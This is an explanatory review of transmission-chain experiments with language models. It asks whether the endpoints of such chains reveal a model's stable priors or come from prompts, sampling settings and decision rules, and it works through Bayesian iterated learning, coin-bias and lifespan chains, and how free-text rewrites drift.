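# Do transmission chains of language models reveal stable priors, or artifacts of prompts and sampling?

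## Passing text from model to model, and what such a chain might show

A transmission chain is an experiment in which a language model rewrites a text, or answers a question, and its output becomes the input for the next model. The same instruction goes in at every step. Written as a rule:

text(t+1) = model(instruction, text(t))

The starting text, text(0), is usually written by a person. Each pass through a model is one step, which some papers call a "generation" or "iteration". The "next model" is normally a fresh call to the same model with no memory of earlier steps, so information can pass from one step to the next only through the text.

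Researchers run such chains because a bias too slight to notice in one rewrite may add up over fifty. They treat the final texts as evidence of what a model is inclined to write, including which tones and values it would spread if it kept receiving its own text. But the result may be an artifact of the instruction, the sampling settings, the measurement or the number of steps, meaning that a different procedure would have produced a different result.

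### From human chains to ChatGPT

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the method, which he called "serial reproduction", in 1932 in the chapter *Experiments on Remembering* of his book *Remembering*. He wanted to know how a story, a rumour or a decorative design changes as it passes from person to person. He thought it tends to end up in a conventional form, and that this form differs enough between groups to tell them apart. Much of the interest in model chains comes from the hope that the form a text ends up in can likewise tell models apart.

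Psychologists later revived the method to study how stereotypes survive retelling. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, an overview of research methods, describes how each person in these experiments passes the material on from memory. A language model has the whole text in its input at every step, so it can't forget a detail between reading and writing. When a detail disappears, the cause is therefore the instruction, the training or chance in sampling.

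In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) ran material from five human studies through ChatGPT (9 January 2023 version). They prompted it to summarize the text, "making sure to make it shorter", and allowed it to omit information. For each study, they ran five chains of three steps. Coders then checked which pieces of the original information remained.

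| Material | What survived better | What survived worse | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple hosting a dinner | Details that fit gender stereotypes (the wife cooks) | Details that do not (the wife goes out for drinks) | 0.058 |
| Flight to Australia | Negative events | Positive events | 0.117 |
| Student's story | Social information (an affair with a professor) | Missed lectures, the weather | 0.321 |
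| Consumer report | Threats (a shoe strap that can sprain ankles) | Other negative or neutral statements | 0.523 |
| Invented creation myths | Negative, social or biologically odd details | Other details | 0.076 |

The advantage is a difference in the proportion of information retained, so 0.058 means roughly 6 percentage points. ChatGPT also tended to interpret ambiguous details in the flight story negatively. For example, a man "taking" an old woman's bag could be helping her or stealing it, and the summaries tended to suggest that he was stealing it.

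All five results went in the same direction as the results with people. Acerbi and Stubbersfield reasoned that people favour such content for evolutionary reasons that cannot apply to a model. They argued that the model's bias must therefore come from its training text, which human preferences had already shaped, and concluded that such content is widespread in that text. They also submitted written evidence on the subject, *Human-like content biases in Large Language Models*, to a House of Lords inquiry.

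The experiment shows that the biases occurred with that chatbot and that prompt, but it is weaker evidence that they came from the training data, because it never varied the other possible causes. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers, which could also have introduced a bias. And the consumer report was meant to help a friend decide on a purchase, so a competent summary should keep its warning about sprained ankles. Acerbi and Stubbersfield thought it unlikely that their prompt alone produced the biases, but acknowledged that they had not tested other wordings and that the results might not extend to later models.

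They also noticed that most of the change happened at the first step, and that a single summary would have shown the same biases. So the experiment is good evidence of what an early-2023 chatbot kept when it summarized a text, but it provides little evidence of where a chain leads. All the chains for a given text started from that same text, so we can't tell whether different texts would have converged.

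### What determines the path of a chain

Developers train base models only to predict text. They train instruction-tuned models further to follow requests, and nearly all the chatbots people use are instruction-tuned. Both kinds write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token and then picking one.

Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 1. These become about 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.55 and 0.45 at temperature 2. The lower the temperature, the more often the software picks the most likely token. Always picking the most likely token is called "greedy decoding".

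The model, the instruction and the sampling settings together determine the transition rule, which is the probability of every output given every input. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule three subscripts, one for each ingredient. The notation makes clear that a model has no transition rule until somebody chooses an instruction and a temperature.

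If a chain runs long enough, it may reach an endpoint distribution, a distribution of texts that further steps don't change. Individual texts can keep changing while the proportions stay the same. Formally, π is an endpoint distribution if π(s′) = Σ π(s) P(s′ | s) for every text s′, where P(s′ | s) is the probability that one step turns text s into s′ and the sum runs over all texts s.

A toy case shows how this works. Sort all texts into hedged and assertive, and suppose that one step turns a hedged text assertive 10% of the time and an assertive text hedged 30% of the time. In the long run three quarters of the texts will be hedged, whatever the starting text, because at that point the two flows cancel (0.75 × 0.10 = 0.25 × 0.30). A few variations are worth having in mind:

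- Reword the instruction so that both probabilities become 20%, and the same model ends at half and half.
- Make them 1% and 3%, and the endpoint is three quarters again, but the chain takes more than ten times as long to get there.
- Make them both zero, and every text stays where it began. There is then no single endpoint distribution to find.

Geng and colleagues point out that real chains are not guaranteed to have a single endpoint distribution, or to converge to one. With greedy decoding, their chains often fell into short loops. Starting from the sentence "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alternated between "start" and "begin", and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins". Both loops are stable, but it would be odd to call either one a value.

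### Three claims that need different evidence

People discussing chain experiments often see that some chains converged, conclude that the endpoint is a property of the model, and then conclude that text in circulation will converge there too. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false.

To show that chains settle under given settings, a researcher has to start from texts that differ on the property of interest, run many chains from each, and show that the differences shrink and stay small. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, did this with Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, at temperature 1. They wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners, from very hedged to absurdly certain, and ran each through 100 chains of 100 steps. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the gap between the highest and lowest averages fell from 4.81 to 0.60, with all the averages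 close to 4.4. In their test of emotion, the chains moved in the same direction but did not converge. Five versions of a post about changing jobs all lost intensity, but after 100 steps their averages still ranged from 1.06 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale, and chains from the second most intense version had a lower average than those from the mildly worded one.

If a chain's endpoint reflects the model rather than the settings, it should stay roughly the same when the chain is rerun with other wordings, tasks and temperatures. Ghafouri and Ferrara used a single transmission instruction, which asked the model to pass on "the important parts" of what it had received. A model could plausibly leave out hedges and emotional outbursts as unimportant, and one told to preserve the author's tone might settle elsewhere. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) varied the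 task, using models from 2023 and 2024. Different phrasings of the same task gave similar results. But texts moved toward a more positive tone when the instruction was to continue the text or take inspiration from it than when it was to rephrase it. Some models also differed from others on the same task, so the endpoint depended on both the model and the task.

Swapping in a different model is a limited test. A different endpoint shows that the model matters, but the same endpoint could result from the instruction, or from a bias the models share because their developers trained them on much the same text.

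The forecast about text in circulation needs evidence from outside the chain, since people choose what to pass on and most of what they read has not been put through the same prompt repeatedly. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, found that a story passed along a human chain survived better when it contained a threat. Other participants, asked whether they would share the same story online, were no more willing to share the threatening version than the neutral one. Negative content, however, had an advantage in both settings. Chain results therefore sometimes carry over to sharing, but we can't tell from the chain alone which ones will.

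An isolated chain also leaves out people's tendency to hold on to their opinions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models a social network in which an AI system edits what users write. In the model's simplest form, each edit moves the expressed opinion a fixed fraction of the way toward the AI's neutral point. A chain of such edits alone always ends at that point, however small the fraction, but people who keep some weight on their original view stop the community short of it. If they all start from the same opinion, each edit covers 10% of the distance, and they give half their weight to their original view, the equations put the community's resting point about 9% of the way to the neutral point. If they give their original view only a tenth of the weight, the figure is about 47%.

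### Moral and political writing

This bears on a claim now common in research and the press, that language models pull moral and political writing toward their own leanings. There is decent evidence of a pull from single edits, without a chain. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), three models revised 86 student essays on self-driving cars, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions shifted the meaning slightly and in scattered directions, while the models shifted it further and in a common direction, even when asked only to fix grammar. In a separate experiment with 100 participants, essays by heavy users of a model were much more often neutral on the question, though participants chose how heavily to use it.

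Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the meaning. All nine still tilted the posts, for instance in favour of feminism and against atheism. The tilt was too small to distinguish from chance for only a few pairings of model and topic.

It is hard to tell whether the edits reflect the models' own opinions. Across models and topics, the tilt in editing correlated only moderately (r = 0.41) with the opinion a model gave when asked for one. On atheism, the models' direct statements were favourable but their edits were unfavourable. Direct questioning is also an unreliable measure of a model's opinions. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how arguments in a prompt affect models' stances, reports earlier findings that small rewordings with the same meaning can change a model's political answers.

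Sometimes the leaning comes from a platform's instructions to the model. When Tsirtsis and colleagues reconstructed the "Explain this post" feature on X, they found that Grok, the model behind it, supported posts against abortion more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. They traced this to one line in X's instructions, which The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026) quotes as telling the model to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". A chain run with that line in place would have repeated its effect at every step, and a reader could easily have mistaken the result for a leaning from Grok's training. The difference matters in practice because a leaning from training is much harder to remove than a line of instructions.

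Chains have not so far given a simple answer on political tilt. When Ghafouri and Ferrara passed texts with arguments for and against a housing reform and a controversial campus speaker through chains of models, the two sides survived about equally well (0.19 of the content on one side, 0.20 on the other). Strong arguments survived better than weak ones (0.25 against 0.14). The similar survival of the two sides need not conflict with the tilt in edited posts, because counting which arguments survive in a two-sided text differs from scoring how far a one-sided post leans.

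### Prior or fixed point

Even a well-established endpoint can mean two things. It may be a prior in the Bayesian sense, the probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. On this reading, each model in the chain infers a hypothesis from what it receives and then produces new data for the next. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts Griffiths and Kalish's 2007 proof that chains of Bayesian learners converge to the learners' prior. It also describes a related experiment in which human chains settled on a rising straight line within four steps, whatever relationship they had started from. If this reading is right, a chain measures something that was in the learner before the experiment began.

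Perez and colleagues prefer to treat an endpoint as the fixed point of a repeated process, partly to avoid assuming that language models have priors as people do. If you repeatedly press the cosine key on a calculator set to radians, the display settles at 0.739, whatever number you start with. That value is a property of the cosine function and doesn't predict what the calculator would show if you repeatedly pressed another key.

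A fixed point is enough to predict what happens when the same process keeps running, but claiming that a model leans a certain way, and would do so under other instructions, requires something closer to a prior. Shortening a story or passing on its important parts does not obviously involve inferring a hypothesis from data, so the endpoint of a rewriting chain counts only as a fixed point until someone shows that the model behaves at each step like the learner in the proof.

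## When a chain's endpoint is the model's prior

The proof that links a chain's endpoint to a prior comes from research on how languages change. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) describes a line of learners. Each one hears the previous learner speak, works out which language could have produced that speech, and speaks that language to the next learner. The proof applies equally to learners who estimate the bias of a coin or the length of a human life, so a "hypothesis" can be anything the learner is trying to infer, and "data" can be anything it receives.

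Each learner begins with a prior p(h) over the hypotheses. It also has a likelihood p(d | h), the probability of seeing data d if hypothesis h is true. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)

Here p(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, with each one weighted by its prior.

A learner needs a decision rule to turn its posterior beliefs into an answer. It could sample, picking a hypothesis with posterior probability 0.7 in 70% of cases. It could always pick the most probable hypothesis, or it could report an average. The theorem is about learners that sample, and much of the disagreement about language models is over whether they sample.

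### Learners who sample

Suppose that, at some point in the chain, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h is exactly p(h). The prior is an endpoint distribution if the same is then true of the next learner. This takes three steps to check:

1. The learner draws its hypothesis from the prior and its data from that hypothesis, so the data it passes on have probability p(d).
2. The next learner receives d with probability p(d) and then picks h with probability p(h | d). By Bayes' rule, the product of the two is p(d | h) p(h).
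3. Summing over all possible data gives the total probability that the next learner picks h. The terms p(d | h) sum to one, which leaves p(h).

Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. By a standard result about chains of this kind, it will also approach the prior from any starting point, as long as it can move between all the hypotheses and doesn't get caught in a fixed cycle.

Griffiths and Kalish also noticed that this procedure is a Gibbs sampler, which statisticians already used to draw from complicated distributions. A Gibbs sampler over two quantities redraws each in turn, given the current value of the other. Here, each learner draws a hypothesis given the data, then new data given the hypothesis. Results about Gibbs samplers therefore apply to the chain, including that the remaining distance to the endpoint shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step.

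The intuition is that the starting data enter the chain only once, while the prior influences every inference. *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007) tested the prediction on people, in the experiment where chains settled on a rising straight line.

The proof needs the following assumptions:

- All learners share the same prior and produce data in the same way. Fresh calls to one model satisfy this, while chains that mix models or include people may not.
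- Each learner sees only what the previous learner produced. (Griffiths and Kalish showed that a very large population, in which everyone learns from a random member, settles at the same proportions.)
- The likelihood that learners use to interpret the data matches the process that really generates the data.
- Learners sample from their posterior.
- The chain can get from any hypothesis to any other and does not cycle. A state that the chain can enter but never leave is called a "sink". If there are several sinks, the starting point affects which one the chain ends in.

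Even when all of these hold, the endpoint is a "prior" only in a broad sense. Griffiths and Kalish warn against treating the prior as innate, since it covers everything that makes a learner quicker to adopt one hypothesis than another, including data from other domains and limits on memory. For a language model, that would include the training text, any later training on human ratings, and presumably the fixed instruction in the prompt.

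Chains of text are harder to interpret because a researcher sees only the data, not the hypotheses behind them. The data converge to their own distribution, p(d), which is the mixture the hypotheses would produce if each were drawn with its prior probability. An ideal chain of texts would therefore show a blend of the model's prior and its writing habits.

### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

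Changing only the decision rule can break the link between prior and endpoint. Griffiths and Kalish worked through a case with two languages, A and B, in which each learner hears one speaker's response to one object. Suppose the languages agree on half of the objects and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. Their formulas then give these endpoints:

| Prior probability of A | Endpoint share of A if learners sample | Endpoint share of A if learners pick the most probable language |
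|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

When the languages agree on an object, the response does not help the learner tell them apart. A learner who picks the most probable language then always chooses A, whether it favours A slightly or strongly. When the languages differ, a single response outweighs any prior below 0.95, so the learner chooses the language that best fits the response. Below that threshold, the strength of the prior does not affect the result, but the overlap between the languages does. If they agree on only a tenth of the objects, the last column falls to 0.76 with the same priors.

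*Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) makes this amplification central to its account of language, arguing that transmission can turn weak biases into strong universals. For the same reason, a chain in which 95% of the final texts share a feature may come from a model with only a slight preference for it.

The endpoint can also depend on how much data is passed along. Griffiths and Kalish simulated learners with 260 possible languages. Four were orderly, with each part of a word standing for part of its meaning, and together they had half of the prior probability. Learners who sampled reached the same endpoint however many examples they received, although more examples slowed the chain. Learners who picked the most probable language never left the four orderly ones when they received one or two examples, but began to adopt others when they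 received three.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

A model in a chain adapts only to what is in its prompt, without being retrained between steps. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the theorem is relevant only if this kind of learning resembles Bayesian inference.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, showed how a language model could use Bayesian inference to learn from its prompt. They assumed that each training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, that determines what tends to follow what. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt that pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian", and then names Marie Curie, it can infer in the same way that a nationality comes next. It averages the predictions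 under each concept, weighted by the concept's posterior probability given the prompt.

Xie et al. proved that as the number of examples in the prompt grows, the model's top-ranked answer becomes the best possible one, even though such prompts look unlike the training documents. The proof assumes that the right concept is distinct enough from the others and that the model has learned the training distribution exactly. They then trained small models on artificial documents generated from five concepts. The models learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. They failed to learn this way when the training documents all came from one concept or had random transitions between words, or when the prompt used a concept missing from the training data.

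This is good evidence that next-word training can produce something like Bayesian inference, but it doesn't help much with inferring a prior from a chain. The proof covers the limit of many examples, where the data outweigh the prior, whereas a chain reveals a prior only because each learner has too little data to outweigh it. The proof also covers only the top-ranked answer, not how widely answers should vary. In the artificial experiments, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%, although the order of independent examples shouldn't matter to a Bayesian learner.

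*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested existing models for the "martingale property", which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data is irrelevant. For example, a researcher shows a model 50 coin tosses and records the probability it gives to heads on the next one. The model then generates 25 more tosses, and the researcher records the probability again. The generated tosses contain no new information, so over many repetitions the average probability should not change. If it drifts, the model is treating its own output as evidence.

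They ran such tests on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though GPT-4 took part in only some of them:

- With coin-like data and 25 made-up tosses, most results fell within the range expected of a Bayesian model. GPT-4 was the main exception.
- With 100 made-up tosses, violations were more frequent.
- With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from Bayesian behaviour in other settings.
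- With short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses, both models tested (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) deviated.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They suggested that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin data. That would be a problem for chain studies, most of which use instruction-tuned models.

How much this weakens the case for reading the endpoint as the model's prior depends on the type of chain. Small errors build up when a model keeps conditioning on its own output. If each draw has a 1% chance of going wrong, a run of 100 draws has a 63% chance of at least one error. A rewriting chain feeds the model's output back to it at every step. In a chain of numerical estimates, the researcher's code can generate the data, so that half of the loop is exact, and each prompt can be short.

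A perfect score on the martingale test would not show which decision rule a model uses, because the test is based only on the probabilities the model gives to the next toss. A model could get all of those right and still always answer with the figure that best fits the data when asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses.

### Reading priors off GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, designed their chains to match the theorem as closely as they could. GPT-4 made an estimate from some data, and a program then generated new data from that estimate using a known likelihood. In their illustration, the model predicts that a 20-year-old man will live to 65. The program then picks a random age between 1 and 65, say 51, for the next prompt. The model predicts that a 51-year-old man will live to 78, and the process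 repeats.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task at temperature 1, which they chose to match the idea of sampling from a posterior. In a 2025 conference version, they identified the model as the April 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo. They picked tasks for which psychologists had already run human chains, so they could compare the endpoints of the human and model chains.

**Causal strength.** GPT-4 received data on how often a gene was active in 16 DNA fragments exposed to a protein and in 16 unexposed ones. It then estimated how strongly the protein and background causes each affected the gene. In one version the protein could only switch the gene on, and in the other it could only switch it off. Each version ran 25 chains from each of four starting points. By Zhu and Griffiths' statistical test, the chains settled by step 7 in the first version and step 8 in the second,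 and their endpoints looked much like those of human chains.

In the coin-bias chains, GPT-4 received the results of ten tosses and predicted the number of heads in 100 tosses. The distribution of estimates moved toward a U shape, with most close to 0% or 100% heads. Chains of people estimating proportions had shown a similar pattern.

**Everyday quantities.** The quantities were men's lifespans, film earnings, film running times, the length of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and cake baking times. The most common values in GPT-4's chains matched those in human chains. The largest difference was in the pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately. GPT-4's answers also tended to vary less than people's.

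Zhu and Griffiths compared models and people by eye, using published graphs, so the resemblance is loose. Their strongest evidence is a separate test on the causal task. They collected new judgments from GPT-4 with different numbers of DNA fragments and tested which prior, combined with the data by Bayes' rule, best predicted them. The candidates were the prior recovered from the chains, a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely, and a "sparse and strong" prior from research on people, which favours a few powerful causes. Prediction errors are root-mean-square differences on a scale from 0 to 1.

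| Task | Measure | Uniform | Sparse and strong | Recovered from chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein switches gene on | Correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| | Error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Protein switches gene off | Correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| | Error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

This is the right kind of test because a prior should predict answers outside the chain that produced it. But when the protein switches the gene on, the recovered prior does only slightly better than the uniform one. When the protein switches the gene off, the recovered prior gives a noticeably higher correlation than the uniform one but a slightly larger error. Errors of 0.19 to 0.27 are also large on a scale of this length.

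The comparison didn't include a learner without a prior, such as one that simply reports the best-fitting strengths. Zhu and Griffiths also used the posterior average to predict each judgment, so the test can't show whether GPT-4 samples from its posterior or reports the average.

They also used the method for forecasts. Given a year in which human-level AI arrives, GPT-4 predicted when superhuman AI would follow, and the program then picked a new year between 2024 and that prediction. The median endpoint was 2042. Similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. These forecasts are much harder to interpret as priors. They have no separate test, every chain began from the same upper limit of 2200, and the theorem would require GPT-4 to assign equal probability to human-level AI arriving in each year between 2024 and the arrival of superhuman AI.

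### The "false prior" objection

Reading the coin result as GPT-4's prior should have looked suspicious, because under that prior almost every coin would land on the same side nearly every time. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) pointed out that a learner with no prior at all would produce the same result.

Suppose the model reports the best-fitting proportion, so that after 3 heads in 10 tosses it predicts 30 in 100. The program then makes ten tosses of a coin with a 30% chance of heads. It may get 2 heads or 5, and the model then predicts 20 or 50. Eventually all ten tosses come up heads or all come up tails. From then on the model predicts 100 or 0, and every later set of tosses has the same result. Biologists call this neutral drift, the loss of variety through repeated random sampling alone.

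Since best-fit reporting doesn't push the estimate up or down on average, the expected proportion of heads stays where it started. Every chain ends at 0 or 1, so the share of chains that end at all heads must equal the starting proportion. Starting points spread evenly around one half therefore produce a symmetrical U-shaped distribution of endpoints. Cui and Yu call this a "false prior" because the repeated tossing creates it.

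A model chain's resemblance to human chains doesn't show that its endpoint matches the model's prior, because human chains can also reach an extreme endpoint without extreme learners. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two experiments in which people passed on an artificial language that contained unpredictable variation. The variation gradually disappeared, although each learner was only weakly biased against it.

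Cui and Yu proposed a simple check, which is to vary the starting value and compare the endpoints. A chain of sampling learners should forget where it began, while a chain of best-fit reporters never does. They reran the coin task on six models, all from 2024, again at temperature 1:

| Model | Result of the coin chains |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Endpoint depends on the start; the share at all heads follows the best-fit formula |
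| GPT-4o | Close to all heads from every start |
| Gemma 2 2B | Similar to GPT-4o, but it avoids predicting all heads |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | A hump around one half from every start |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Concentrated at low proportions from every start |

None of these is the GPT-4 snapshot that Zhu and Griffiths used, so Cui and Yu showed only that best-fit reporting could have produced the original coin result. Still, the six models differ so much on a simple task that assuming any particular decision rule without checking would be unwise. The result for GPT-4o mini also shows that setting the temperature to 1 doesn't make a model sample from a posterior. Temperature acts on token probabilities, and if nearly all the probability is on "30", the model will nearly always output 30.

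For men's lifespans, by contrast, all six models settled on similar distributions whatever the starting age. The best-fitting lifespan for a man of 51 is 51, because an age picked at random from his life is most likely to be 51 if he dies at 51. A chain that always reported the best fit would therefore drift down toward age 1. None of the models did this, so their answers must have drawn on some knowledge of how long people live.

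GPT-4o mini, then, behaved as if it were reporting the value that best fit the data in the coin task, but it used background knowledge in the lifespan task. The decision rule seems to depend on both the model and the task, so a successful check on one task is weak evidence about another.

#### Why GPT-4o ended at all heads

GPT-4o's endpoint didn't depend on where the chain started, but it still doesn't look like a belief about coins. Cui and Yu found that the model avoided predicting zero heads. If its predictions are otherwise close to the best fit, that avoidance alone is enough to explain the endpoint.

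A chain that reaches ten tails in a row would normally stay there forever. But if the model predicts a small chance of heads instead of zero, heads will eventually reappear and the chain will leave that state. After ten heads, the model does predict 100%, so all heads is then the only state a chain can't leave, and every chain eventually ends there, wherever it starts.

Cui and Yu thought that avoiding zero might reflect a prior. That is plausible, since a sensible person who had seen ten tails would not rule out heads either. But the chain turns a slight reluctance to answer zero into near-certainty that coins land heads. If the model had been reluctant to answer 100 instead, the same chain would have ended at all tails.

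### The coin chain in numbers

The coin task is simple enough to solve exactly, so we can calculate how well a 12-step chain distinguishes these learners. We calculated the figures in the rest of this section, except those attributed to a named source.

Let θ be the current estimate of the chance of heads. At each step the program simulates ten tosses with θ as the chance of heads, and the learner reports a new θ. The learners differ in their decision rule and their prior. The prior is either Beta(1,1), which is flat, or Beta(0.1,0.1), which is U-shaped and puts most of its probability on chances of heads near 0 or 1.

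| Learner | Endpoint | Influence of the start left after 12 steps | Spread of answers to "3 heads in 10" (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples, flat prior | Flat, variance 0.083 | 11% | 0.13 |
| Samples, U-shaped prior | U-shaped, variance 0.208 | 79% | 0.14 |
| Reports the best fit | All heads or all tails, in proportions set by the start | 100% | 0 |
| Reports the posterior average, flat prior | Hump around one half, variance 0.046 | 11% | 0 |

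"Influence of the start" is the share of the initial distance from one half that remains in the average estimate. For a learner that samples with a Beta(a,a) prior, each step multiplies that distance by 10/(10 + 2a), which is 0.833 for the flat prior and 0.980 for the U-shaped one. Over twelve steps, these factors compound to the 11% and 79% in the table.

For the best-fit reporter the factor is 1, so a chain that starts at 3 heads in 10 ends at all heads with probability 0.3. Chains take a while to reach an extreme. The expected value of θ(1−θ), which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0 at either extreme, falls by a tenth at each step, so 28% of its starting value remains after 12 steps.

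The flat-prior sampler is easy to recognise. If half of the chains start at 0.3 and half at 0.7, the gap between their averages falls from 0.40 to about 0.04 in 12 steps. The best-fit reporter, which has no prior, is harder to distinguish from the sampler with a U-shaped prior, because the reporter's gap stays at 0.40 and the sampler's falls only to 0.32. With 33 chains from each start, roughly what 100 chains would allow if divided among three starts, the standard error of the gap is about 0.1, so the two would be practically indistinguishable. Halving the gap for the sampler with the U-shaped prior would take about 35 steps.

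The shape of the final distribution doesn't distinguish the two learners either. For chains that start at 0.3, the average of θ(1−θ) after 12 steps is 0.059 for the best-fit reporter and 0.051 for the U-shaped sampler. If a researcher pools chains from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, a natural step with Zhu and Griffiths' choice of starting points, both learners produce a symmetrical U.

This may also explain an oddity in Zhu and Griffiths' results. They list the coin chains as converging at the first step, but describe a gradual shift toward the U shape. They tested the causal chains for convergence with a Mann-Whitney test, which mainly detects whether values in one set tend to be higher than in another. If they used it for the coins too, it would have missed estimates spreading out equally in both directions.

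### Why forgetting the start is not enough

If a chain's endpoint depends on its start, the chain can't be revealing a single prior, unless it hasn't run for long enough. Cui and Yu's test is therefore a good way to reject the claim that the endpoint is the model's prior. They also suggested that an endpoint that doesn't depend on the start typically signals a specific prior, which is a less cautious inference.

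The learner that reports its posterior average also has a flat prior, and the influence of its starting point fades exactly as fast as it does for the flat-prior sampler. But its estimates end up in a hump around one half, with a variance of 0.046, compared with 0.083 for the prior. A researcher who assumed that it was sampling would wrongly conclude that its prior favors roughly fair coins. The two Claude models' estimates ended in a similar hump. Their priors may really favor fair coins, which would be reasonable, but we can't tell from the endpoint alone.

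The decision rule alone can produce three different endpoints from one prior. Learners with a flat prior end up with a flat distribution if they sample, a hump if they report the average, and all heads or all tails if they pick the most probable value, which under a flat prior is the value that best fits the data.

The forecasting chains have the same weakness. If a model answered every question about superhuman AI by adding ten years to the date it had just received for human-level AI, the median answer would settle at about 2043, almost the same as Zhu and Griffiths' 2042. The program picks the next date at random between 2024 and the model's answer, so each step roughly halves the influence of the starting date, which nearly disappears within a few steps. Nobody has shown that GPT-4 used such a rule, but the rule would have produced much the same result with no distribution of beliefs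 behind it.

Two further checks are easy to run. One is to ask the same question many times. If a learner that samples is told that a coin landed heads 3 times in 10, its answers should have a standard deviation of about 13 or 14 heads in 100, whereas both kinds of reporter give the same answer every time. This separates the best-fit reporter from the U-shaped sampler, which a 12-step chain can't do. The standard deviation has to match the predicted value, though, since random noise in the answers would also produce some scatter.

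The other check is to change how much data each learner receives. Under the theorem, this should affect how fast the chain converges but not its endpoint. For the learner that reports a posterior average, the endpoint changes. If it sees a single toss, it can only answer one third or two thirds, and the variance of its estimates is 0.028. With ten tosses, the variance is 0.046. The flat-prior sampler's variance is 0.083 in both cases.

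Neither check is easy to apply to a chain that rewrites text, because nobody has specified the hypotheses or the likelihood. Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts about sweeteners lost most of their initial differences in assertiveness, as expected if the model has a prior over how assertive such a text should be. But a model that moves every text partway toward a moderate tone would produce the same convergence, just as the learner that reports averages pulls every coin toward one half.

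## Measuring where free text is heading

A researcher can plot the path of a coin chain directly because it passes on numbers, but has to turn each text in a rewriting chain into a number first. Perez and colleagues published a method for this at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. It uses software to score every text and a formula to calculate an attractor from the scores, and both steps can produce artifacts.

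### Six models, three tasks, 1,800 chains

The six models, all from 2023 and 2024, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 in two sizes (8B and 70B), Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each worked on three tasks. It had to rephrase a text "without modifying its meaning", create a new text by taking inspiration from the one it received, or continue it. Every model did every task with 20 starting texts, five times each, for 50 steps. That makes 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts, all at temperature 0.8. (Smaller side experiments varied the temperature, the prompts and the fine-tuning, or mixed two models in one chain.)

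Perez and colleagues started from human-written texts: five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments. They chose the texts by their scores on properties such as toxicity, for which they took five comments spaced evenly between the least and the most toxic in a large collection.

One of these comments is a furious message from a Vietnam veteran, who calls the recipient an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 steps of "continue", GPT-3.5 was writing a eulogy for a beloved friend. "Take inspiration" led to a reflection on authentic relationships, and "rephrase" led to a curt note ending a friendship.

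Four automatic scores tracked such changes:

| Property | How the software computes it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Detoxify, a classifier trained on comments that people had labelled, estimates the probability that the text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable | 0 to 1 |
| Positivity | VADER combines ratings of positive and negative words | −1 to 1 |
| Difficulty | The Gunning-Fog index combines average sentence length with the share of long words; readers usually interpret it as years of schooling | No fixed maximum |
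| Length | Number of characters | No fixed maximum |

### From scores to an attractor

For each combination of model, task and property, Perez and colleagues plotted the score of the last text against the score of the starting text, with one dot per chain. They then fitted a straight line:

final = I + s × initial

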